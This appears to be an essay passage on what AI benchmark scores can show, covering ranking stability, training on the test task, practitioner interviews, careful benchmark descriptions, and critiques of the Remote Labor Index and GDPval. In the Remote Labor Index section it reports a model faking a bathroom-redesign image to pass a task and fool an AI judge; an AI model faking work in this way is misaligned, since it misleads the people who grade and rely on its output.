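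The researchers should measure how accurate the predictions are as well as how bold. Because scores are correlated across subjects, people who believe they are looking at an intelligence test might make better guesses about first aid than people who refuse to guess beyond the list. The same belief might also lead to worse guesses about a model with an unusual weakness. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

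The evidence so far suggests that the "general intelligence" label accounts for only some of the problems in reading benchmark results. Arguments over whether a perfect score amounts to AGI depend heavily on the label. Hidden weaknesses, unreliable answers and badly chosen questions also occur in benchmarks without the label, although it probably makes readers less likely to look for them. Misleading comparisons and undisclosed funding would continue whatever a benchmark was called.

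### Does an ambitious label direct effort to real weaknesses?

Defenders of ambitious labels can accept all of this and still say the benefits are worth it. A benchmark that claims to show what separates machines from people gives researchers a reason to work on that gap. ARC Prize describes a feedback loop in which each version of its test raises new research questions, advances in AI lead to answers, and those answers shape the next version.

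The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition nearly quadrupled in a year, and Faisal reports that the winning solutions are open source and run offline, so other researchers can study them. Before that, o3's score of 3% had shown where models were weak. If ARC Prize had called its test "coloured grid puzzles", fewer people might have tried to solve it.

Raji and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this reply. They write that the current deep learning movement would not have been possible without ImageNet. ImageNet's builders wanted to cover the whole world of objects, and produced a collection with 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the most popular earlier collections. A more modest aim might have led to a smaller collection.

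But tests with practical aims have also attracted a great deal of effort, without needing a claim about intelligence. The US government put more than $6.5 million into a face recognition challenge in the 1990s, and Netflix ran a public competition from 2006 to 2009 to improve its film recommendations. The ARC competition also offers money, including a $150,000 bonus pool that four teams shared in 2026, so nobody can tell how many entrants were drawn by the "general intelligence" label rather than the prize.

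The label can also misdirect research. In the 1960s, many AI researchers treated chess as a test of machine intelligence. Raji and colleagues recount that these researchers concentrated on methods for searching through possible moves, which worked very well for chess, and neglected other problems. An ambitious label makes this mistake harder to notice, because people who think they are working on intelligence have less reason to ask whether they are only working on chess.

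Ambition helps when people decide what to test and what to work on, but the misreadings come later, when people interpret the scores. A builder can therefore be ambitious when she explains why she chose her questions and modest when she reports the results. ARC Prize could say that it picked these games because people learn them quickly and AI models couldn't, and then report that a model finished all of them. Researchers would still know which weakness to work on. Similarly, the household builder could write that she included 20 questions about eviction because every model she tried had got them wrong.

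## What are scores useful for without a claim about intelligence?

People mostly look at benchmark scores to choose a model, improve one, or decide whether one is good enough to use. They can do all three without knowing how intelligent the model is, so a benchmark that doesn't measure intelligence can still be useful. Each use depends on a different feature of the score.

### Order, level and trait

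Scores can rank models correctly without accurately predicting how often they will be right or identifying the trait behind their performance. Suppose a housing adviser writes 100 new tenancy questions that turn out to be harder than the household builder's. Model A's score drops from 60% to 45%, and Model B's from 80% to 68%. The old scores ranked the models correctly but overstated how well they would do on questions like the new ones. A tenant who expected Model B to be right four times in five would find it right about two times in three. Neither set of scores shows why Model B does better, which could be because it reasons well about law or because it was trained on more legal text.

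A family choosing between these two models for tenancy advice needs to know only which one scores higher. If they are deciding whether to act on Model B's advice without asking a solicitor, they need to know how high it scores, because the better of two models can still give bad advice. General intelligence matters most to someone who wants to predict how a model will handle tasks unlike any on the benchmark. Epoch AI has such people in mind when it says that a good benchmark tests more than whether AI can do one specific task. Their need is real, but most people who consult a benchmark have a narrower question.

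### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, thinks benchmarks reliably rank models. In an essay for the institute, he calls rankings, rather than absolute scores, the "primary scientific export" of machine learning benchmarks. He accepts most of the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks encourage narrow research and that researchers game them. Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but researchers put them on the internet and competed on them for years. The field still made progress this way, so Hardt concludes that the benchmarks must have worked in some sense. His evidence is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another, while accuracy figures don't.

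The clearest example comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took pictures from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. This gave them 10,000 new images, enough to keep the chance error in a score to about one point either way.

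Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues estimate that the ImageNet loss equaled about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
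| NASNet Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The models that swapped places at the top were almost level on both tests, so the swap means little.

An obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test images. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was roughly

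new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

so a 10-point lead on the old images became a lead of about 11 points on the new ones. They think the new images were simply a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they got the original accuracies back almost exactly. The level had therefore depended on small details of how people picked the pictures.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a much bigger change. They assembled 1,000 classes that ImageNet doesn't contain, with 1,000 pictures in each, and used software to match pictures to classes by their captions. Nobody checked the labels, and many were wrong. They then trained nine well-known model designs, starting with AlexNet from 2012, from scratch on the new pictures, with the same budget for adjusting each design's settings. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on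 ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. The best design was also about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both collections.

Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every model, so their result is about designs. It suggests that researchers who relied on ImageNet scores were choosing better designs, and would have chosen much the same ones with a different collection of pictures. It doesn't show that a finished system will keep its rank on a new kind of task, and Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending the finding to scores used as measures of a model's capabilities.

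Rankings also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that models' accuracy on the original labels was closely related to their accuracy on corrected labels among weaker models, but less so among the best. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label. A model near the top can therefore gain points partly by guessing which label the original annotators preferred.

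### When preparation changes the order

ImageNet gave all its competitors the same training images. Language model developers choose their own training data and often keep it secret, so a model may rank higher only because its developer prepared it better for that kind of test. Hardt compares this to choosing between a worse student who prepared well for an exam and a better student who prepared less.

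In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured how much "training on the test task" affects benchmark results. They use the term for any use of knowledge about a benchmark's type of task during training, such as adding many multiple-choice questions to the training data. This differs from contamination because the model doesn't need to see the benchmark's own items, and they don't regard it as cheating.

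Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models and compared those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe in technical reports how they trained models on material similar to benchmark questions. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. When they tested the models again, they found no significant difference between newer and older ones.

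The extra training also changed the models' rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average move was 4.8 places and the largest was 16.

A further experiment suggests that the newer models had become better at multiple choice, without necessarily knowing more. Evaluators usually score two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common sense), by checking which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead when scored this way, but they led by a wide margin when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options as MMLU does. When they removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead there disappeared.

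Whether this makes a ranking wrong depends on what someone wants to know. A tenant should discount a model's lead if it comes from practice at multiple-choice questions, but not if it comes from training on housing law. A company that plans to retrain one of the models on its own cases should be wary of both kinds of lead, because the trailing model might catch up after the same training.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same preparation before the test. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

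### Rankings of recent language models

Rankings of language models are less stable than rankings of image classifiers were. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 openly available models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52 for the models as released, so two benchmarks agreed on roughly 76% of pairs on average. (Epoch AI found similar agreement in its own data, using a different statistic.) Even between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau was only 0.55.

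Zhang and colleagues then trained every model on examples from each benchmark's training set before testing it on that benchmark. Average agreement between benchmarks rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs, and improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect from a method that needs no separate training data. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, differed at first but became much more consistent once every model had adapted to the task.

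When Zhang and colleagues gave models equal preparation, a single component explained 86% of the variance in the models' scores. This supports the case for a general ability by weakening one rival explanation of the remaining differences between benchmarks. It isn't conclusive, because the models also differed greatly in size and training compute. The component also reflects what a model could do after further training, which Zhang and colleagues call its "potential". They accept that testing models as released is still useful for judging whether those models are ready to use.

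Equal preparation might also improve developers' behaviour. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats competition on a benchmark as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer could gain by changing its strategy alone. With equal tuning before the test, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, in which the models rank by their underlying quality.

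But none of this shows how far to trust a ranking of the leading models of 2026. The largest model that Zhang and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters, and outsiders usually can't freely retrain the leading companies' models. Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, cites a 2026 study in which close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separated the leading models at all.

Hardt doesn't claim that the stability of the ImageNet years extends to benchmarks that combine many tasks, partly because adding a weak model can change the order of the strong ones. Suppose the household builder ranks models by their average position across her four domains. Models A and B each come first in two domains and second in two, so they tie at 1.5. She then adds Model C, which scores 75 in both health domains (medicine labels and food safety) and 10 in both paperwork domains. Model B falls to third in the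 health domains, so its average slips to 2 and Model A wins. If Model C had instead scored 10 in the health domains and 65 in the paperwork domains, Model B would have won. She can avoid this problem by adding up correct answers, though the total still depends on her weights.

A model's rank on one kind of task can also be a poor guide to its rank on another. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models' ranks on tests of common sense with their ranks on the tasks such tests might help people choose a model for. Models typically moved by six or seven places between the two rankings, and the top threes had little overlap. It tested older open models, including Pythia and OPT, so the figures may not apply to current systems. But Epoch AI's trial of its own work found a 17-point gap between two current models that roughly tied on Epoch's index.

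Hardt's position therefore needs to be narrower for today's language models. A ranking is most trustworthy when the questions resemble the intended use, people will ask them in a similar way, and the gap between models is larger than chance would explain. Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

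### Guiding development and certifying readiness

In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo separates two uses of the same score. As a compass, it helps a team see whether its changes are making a model better. As a certificate, it justifies letting other people rely on the model. A compass is useful if it ranks models roughly correctly, even when the scores themselves are inaccurate. For a certificate, the score itself has to be meaningful in the setting where people will use the system.

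Koyejo thinks this explains why arguments about benchmarks don't get resolved. A policy researcher says that an MMLU score certifies almost nothing about fitness for real use, and a machine learning researcher replies that the field would lack direction without benchmarks. Both can be right, because the first is objecting to the use of scores to certify models, while the second is defending their use to guide research. It is a mistake to use a score produced for one of these purposes for the other without new evidence.

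Errors in the two jobs also affect different people. If the household builder wrongly concludes that a new version is better at income tax, the developer who trusts her may waste a training run and can then try something else. If a company wrongly certifies the assistant as safe for reading medicine labels, the people harmed are families who had no part in the testing.

This problem is hardest for regulators. A company can run a small trial before committing, but a regulator often has to either rely on public evidence in advance or act after something has gone wrong. Developers will also train towards whatever score a rule requires. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) similarly criticizes AI oversight for relying on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test".

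Koyejo thinks that using scores to rank models and guide research also needs justification. The ImageNet results show that models can keep the same ranking on a harder set of similar questions, but Koyejo doesn't take this to be true of benchmarks in general. If developers train towards a test to different degrees, its rankings can steer a whole field in the wrong direction.

### When practitioners found scores sufficient

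Koyejo's distinction draws on interviews with people who use benchmarks at work. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States that September. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but they disagreed about whether a better score was enough to decide anything.

In research, a benchmark score was often enough evidence by itself. One participant said that a paper proposing a new method wouldn't get published unless the method beat the benchmark. People working on products and policy usually wanted more evidence, even when their own team had built the benchmark for a specific task. A participant who developed safety tests was nervous when colleagues said a benchmark score showed that a model was ready to launch, because nobody could know how people would use the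 model.

Low scores influenced decisions more than high ones. A team could respond to a drop in score by looking for a mistake, and one research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A good result was rarely enough to launch a model. But a software developer said he had never seen anyone launch a model, or decide against it, because of a benchmark.

Several participants had particular trouble interpreting score levels. An AI engineer described a legal benchmark on which models scored between 70% and 80%. He couldn't tell whether to rely on them or wait for 95%, and 75% might be very good if human lawyers scored 60%. A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but of little use for comparing two people. His comparison implies that scores work best for tracking successive versions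 of the same model, which casts some doubt on rankings too.

Participants were most satisfied when the benchmark measured what they wanted a system to do. For those working on speech recognition, the proportion of words a system gets wrong was a simple metric that matched their goal well. But a doctoral student working on medical AI found that scores on multiple-choice questions didn't reflect how models performed in clinical settings.

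Nineteen interviews can't show how common any of these views are. Hardy and colleagues recruited participants partly through referrals and social media, and nearly all were men. Participants may also have made their decisions sound more careful than they were. Models have changed a lot since 2024, but the reasons participants gave, such as not knowing how customers will use a product, don't depend on which models they had in mind.

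### What a certificate needs instead

The research engineer wanted to know whether a change had helped, and the launch team wanted to know what would happen when customers arrived. Nobody in these examples needed to know how intelligent a model was. Hardy and colleagues make the same point about hiring, arguing that an employer filling a particular job should care more about a candidate's experience with the job's tasks than about a broad trait such as intelligence.

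Some employers would disagree, especially if the job is likely to change, and a measure of general ability could be useful to them. It still wouldn't show that a model is ready, because readiness also depends on the people and procedures around the model. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools at an American hospital. The tools had been accurate when tested against experts' labels, but none met the expectations that this accuracy had created.

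To certify her assistant for questions about medicine labels, the household builder would have to find out who will use it, how they phrase their questions and what they do with a wrong answer. She could run a trial with real families and ask pharmacists to check the replies. Suppose they check 1,000 replies and find no dangerous ones. If the replies are independent and typical, she can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous replies is below about 0.3%, because at any higher rate she would see 1,000 safe replies in a row less than one time in twenty. With a million questions a year, there could still be as many as 3,000 dangerous replies. Whether that risk is acceptable depends partly on what families would do without the assistant, which she couldn't learn from a higher score for general intelligence.

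## How should a benchmark of chosen questions be described?

A score of 75% doesn't show that half the questions were about health, or that no pharmacist checked Model A's replies to real families. The builder of the household benchmark has to write these facts down, preferably alongside the score.

### What to include

Bean and colleagues end their review of 445 benchmarks with eight recommendations, each with its own checklist. They wrote these for benchmarks that claim to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, so they ask authors to define it and show that the tasks reflect it. A builder who claims only that a model answered certain questions has less to prove, but most of the checklist still applies. She should say what her subject excludes, check that models don't fail merely because of the answer format, justify the number of questions, and look at what kinds of mistakes the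 models make. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for every skipped step.

For a benchmark of chosen questions, a truthful description states:

- what the items are, how many there are and where they came from
- who chose them, and why an AI should be able to answer them
- what counts as a good answer, and who decided
- which topics and kinds of question the builder left out
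- how much each domain counts towards the total, and whose needs those weights reflect
- the result in each domain, with its uncertainty and the conditions of the test
- which claims the score does not support

A benchmark's builders can describe its questions accurately but then claim that they measure something broader. The GSM8K paper accurately describes the benchmark's contents as grade-school mathematics problems, but adds that these are useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to logical reasoning.

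### Two descriptions of the same benchmark

Suppose the household builder drew her tenancy questions at random from a year of calls to an English tenants' advice line, and three specialists wrote the questions on the other subjects. She could announce her results like this:

> HouseholdReasoning-400 tests whether AI can reason about everyday life. Its 400 expert-written questions cover what every household needs to know. Model A comes first with 75%, so families can now trust AI with three out of four problems at home.

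Or she could write this:

> Household Advice Questions (England) is a set of 400 questions that I think a home assistant should answer correctly, with 100 each on medicine labels, food safety, tenancy law and income tax. I chose these subjects because a wrong answer can cost people their health, home or savings. I left out childcare, first aid and benefit claims. The tenancy questions are a random sample of last year's calls to one advice line. A pharmacist, a food inspector and a tax adviser wrote the others, so those results apply only to the questions I asked. For each question, two specialists agreed in advance which facts an answer must include. They marked an answer wrong if it left one out or added dangerous advice. I asked each model every question once, with web search turned off. On tenancy law, Model A got 60 right (95% interval 50–69%) and Model B got 80 (71–87%). Model A got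 90 right on medicine labels, 90 on food safety and 60 on income tax. Model B got 70, 70 and 76. If all four subjects count equally, Model A scores 75% and Model B scores 74%, but asking the questions again could reverse that order. A household that asks little about health should prefer Model B. I have not tested either model on other subjects or with real families, and I make no claim about their reasoning or intelligence.

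The table explains the changes.

| Overclaiming version | Careful version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "HouseholdReasoning-400" | "Household Advice Questions (England)" | The old name claims an ability. The new one gives the subject and the country whose law applies. |
| "what every household needs to know" | Four subjects and three omissions | A parent can now see that childcare is missing and object. |
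| "expert-written" | Where each set of questions came from | Callers, not experts, supplied the tenancy questions. |
| "comes first with 75%" | Both totals and every subject score | The lead is only four questions out of 400, while the models differ by 16 to 20 points on each subject. |
| "three out of four problems at home" | Numbers of questions answered correctly | The builder did not sample the problems that households have. |
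| "families can now trust AI" | "I have not tested either model […] with real families" | Whether families can rely on a model also depends on what they do with its wrong answers. |

The careful version gives intervals only for tenancy law, because the builder drew only those questions at random from a larger set. She therefore makes a claim about tenancy calls in general, but her claims about other topics cover only the questions on her list.

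The careful version is also several times as long, and few journalists would print it. If they have room for only one sentence, she could offer this: "Model B correctly answered 80 of 100 questions from an English tenants' advice line, and Model A answered 60."

### Publishing every answer

Even when a benchmark is described carefully, readers still have to trust its scoring. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish each item, the test conditions, each model's response and the score it received. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

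The researchers found problems that an average score would hide, including one in bAbI Task 15, a test of basic deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers analysed which models got which questions right, 1,000 questions fell into three groups. In one group every answer was "sheep", in another nearly every answer was "wolf", and in the third most answers were "mouse" or "cat". A model's score therefore depended on which animals it tended to name as well as on its ability to deduce.

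Results for individual questions can also help find mistakes in an answer key. For each question, the researchers calculated the correlation between models' scores on that question and their scores on the rest of the benchmark. If stronger models are no more likely than weaker ones to get a question right, the question may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. The researchers found some questions like this in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, even though experts had reviewed it.

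The household builder should use that check to decide which questions to reread, not which to delete. If she tested only Models A and B, every question that Model B alone got right would have a correlation of −1 with the rest, because Model A has the higher total. Many of those would be good questions about tenancy law.

A tenant benefits mainly because she can look up a case like her own and read the model's answer. She may find that most of Model B's 20 wrong answers were about shared houses, which matters a great deal if she lives in one.

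Publishing items lets them leak into training data. To limit this, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests holding some items back, giving access only to verified users, or releasing everything after a fixed delay. If the household builder keeps half of her questions secret, she could publish them with the models' answers once she has replaced them with new ones. The extra work is moderate, since the models' responses already exist and she only has to convert, check and upload them. Maintaining a shared archive for everyone costs much more and needs funding.

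### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of its sample. The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped categories that require physical work, teamwork or contact with the client, and those whose results take time to judge. They bought most of the projects from freelancers, as examples of past work, for $41 on average. After checking, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture, game design and audio production. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours.

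Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Mazeika and colleagues define the "automation rate" as the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best system, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model of that name scored 41.3% in November 2026.

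Mazeika and colleagues list their exclusions and warn that an AI scoring 100% "may still underperform humans on types of work that we do not evaluate". They also say they left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects. Leaving it out makes the score lower than it would be for Upwork as a whole. Leaving out teamwork and contact with clients may make the score higher, if AI is bad at those, and the score can't be used to tell which effect is larger.

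The same researchers claim more elsewhere. They write in a caption that the 2.5% result shows that most economically valuable remote work "currently remains far beyond" the capabilities of AI systems. That was probably true in October 2025, but 240 projects from 23 selected categories are weak evidence for it. They also present RLI as close to the diversity of real freelance work, but they made that comparison by classifying the names of Upwork's categories, so a category with a thousand jobs counted as much as one with ten. They acknowledge in an appendix that actual jobs are more skewed towards software.

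RLI's publicity makes broader claims. The Center for AI Safety, which made RLI with Scale AI, says in its newsletter *AISN #76* that RLI's projects are "designed to be representative of real remote work across the economy". Scale AI introduced RLI as a way to answer the question "Can AI actually automate jobs?" But a job usually includes meetings, colleagues and changes of plan, and RLI's makers deliberately excluded work that depends on these.

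A description of rising scores should also state how the test conditions changed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, and concludes that the trend "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing". But the conditions also changed between launch and July. At launch, some agents had one hour per project by default, and no model spent more than $30. In July, models had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a second agent that criticized drafts until the work improved. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. These changes are sensible for finding out what AI can do, but they mean better models account for only part of the rise.

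It also matters who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human graders gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model that was supposed to have produced the picture. The AI judge still ranked the models in almost the right order, so it could be used to compare them, but anyone who publishes its scores should say that no human graded the work.

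### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built by starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, OpenAI selected 44 occupations, choosing those with the highest total pay among the ones done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI has released 220 of these tasks, five for each occupation.

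Other professionals compared unlabelled work by models and people. In October 2025 they judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as the human's or better, the highest score at the time. Much stronger models have come out since, so this figure doesn't show what AI can do now. The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so whether work counts "as good as the human's" depends partly on who grades it.

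Patwardhan and colleagues describe GDPval as "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible occupational tasks". They leave out physical work, tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, and tasks that involve personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. They also point out that each prompt supplies the full context, but workers often have to find out what a task requires. When they supplied less context, the models did worse.

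The benchmark's score is not a share of the economy, even for the occupations it covers, though its name encourages people to read it that way. Patwardhan and colleagues used pay to choose the occupations but released five tasks for each, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. Their wording is also loose in places. Right after reporting the 47.6%, they write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which is inconsistent with that figure unless they were counting something else.

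Comparing GDPval and RLI shows how much it matters to describe a benchmark's items. Both groups say they test AI on economically valuable work, and both count a tie with the human as a success. Yet in the same month the top scores were 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on RLI. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on both, and none scored above 2.1% on RLI. Someone who knew only the phrase "economically valuable work" would think one of the results must be wrong.

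The difference in the two benchmarks' tasks probably explains much of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. They excluded most writing from RLI and included a lot of video, 3D modelling and design, which models were bad at in 2025. RLI's projects also took people longer, an average of 29 hours compared with 7 for GDPval's tasks.

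### Readers who never reach the caveats

A careful description may not help people who read only the headline. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* told readers that AI agents fail at "97% of real remote work tasks". When Fable 5's score came out, a headline in The Decoder described a share of RLI's projects as "16 percent of freelance jobs". Readers of either would not know that RLI leaves out tutoring and most writing.

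But some readers do describe results within the benchmark's scope. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the same rise as an increase in the success rate on RLI, and listed the kinds of projects RLI includes. Journalists aren't solely to blame for broader readings, because RLI's makers had themselves generalized from their projects to remote work as a whole.

Builders should therefore state the scope in the words people copy, mainly the benchmark's name, the metric's name and the unit. "Automation rate" sounds like the share of work that machines have taken over. "Projects a client would accept" would be more accurate and just as easy to print. Reporting counts also helps. Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explained that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. A headline figure of "35 of 218 projects" would have let readers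 see that some were missing.

### Names that attract attention

Another objection is that a modest name attracts less attention, and therefore less money for the next version. This is plausible, since "240 Freelance Projects" would probably have been less famous than "Remote Labor Index".

But builders can attract attention without mentioning intelligence. The Center for AI Safety promoted RLI partly by contrasting it with earlier benchmarks that measure AIs "on their intelligence", and Anthropic includes RLI in its table of results for Claude Fable 5.2. People care about paid work, and they care about keeping their homes. The builder of the household benchmark could open her announcement with the tenant whose landlord changed the locks while she was in hospital, which is more interesting than "household reasoning" and claims nothing the builder can't show. A plain name may still attract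 less attention, which is a real loss, but the extra attention would have gone to a claim she couldn't support.

### Buyers and regulators who want one number

A company choosing between two assistants, or a regulator deciding whether a rule applies, will have to reduce a page of results to a single figure or verdict. It is reasonable for them to ask the benchmark's builder to do it.

She can give them one, as long as she says what it is for. RLI shows why the purpose matters. Mazeika and colleagues counted the projects each model completed and also added up what clients had paid for them. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both completed 2.1% of the projects, but Grok 4's were worth $858 and Sonnet 4.5's $1,280. GPT-5 completed 1.7%, worth $1,180, so it ranked below Grok 4 by count but above it by dollar value. These totals come from four or five projects per model, so neither ranking means much.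 A client with many small jobs would want the count, and someone estimating lost income would want the dollar value.

The household builder could put a calculator on her website that asks buyers what they need help with and gives each of them a single total weighted to match. For a regulator, a minimum score in each domain would be safer than a minimum total, because a high score on tax couldn't make up for dangerous advice about medicines. A single general index would help buyers and regulators less, because it can't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. Hong found that even the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

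### What builders can control

A benchmark's builder chooses its name, its headline result, the claims in its press release and how much of the data to publish. She can also correct mistakes quickly, starting with her own. RLI's makers have more control than most, because 230 of their 240 projects are private and Scale AI's staff run the human evaluations. They could require every listed score to include the number of projects, the budget and the time limit.

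Benchmark builders have less control over how other people describe and use their tests. Anthropic lists RLI under "Knowledge work", though it includes animation and 3D modelling, which few people would connect with that heading. Builders also can't stop developers from training for their tests, or make a minister read more than the total score.

The builder of the household benchmark also can't stop a company from advertising Model A as "the best household reasoner", but she can publish the 40 tenancy questions that Model A got wrong.
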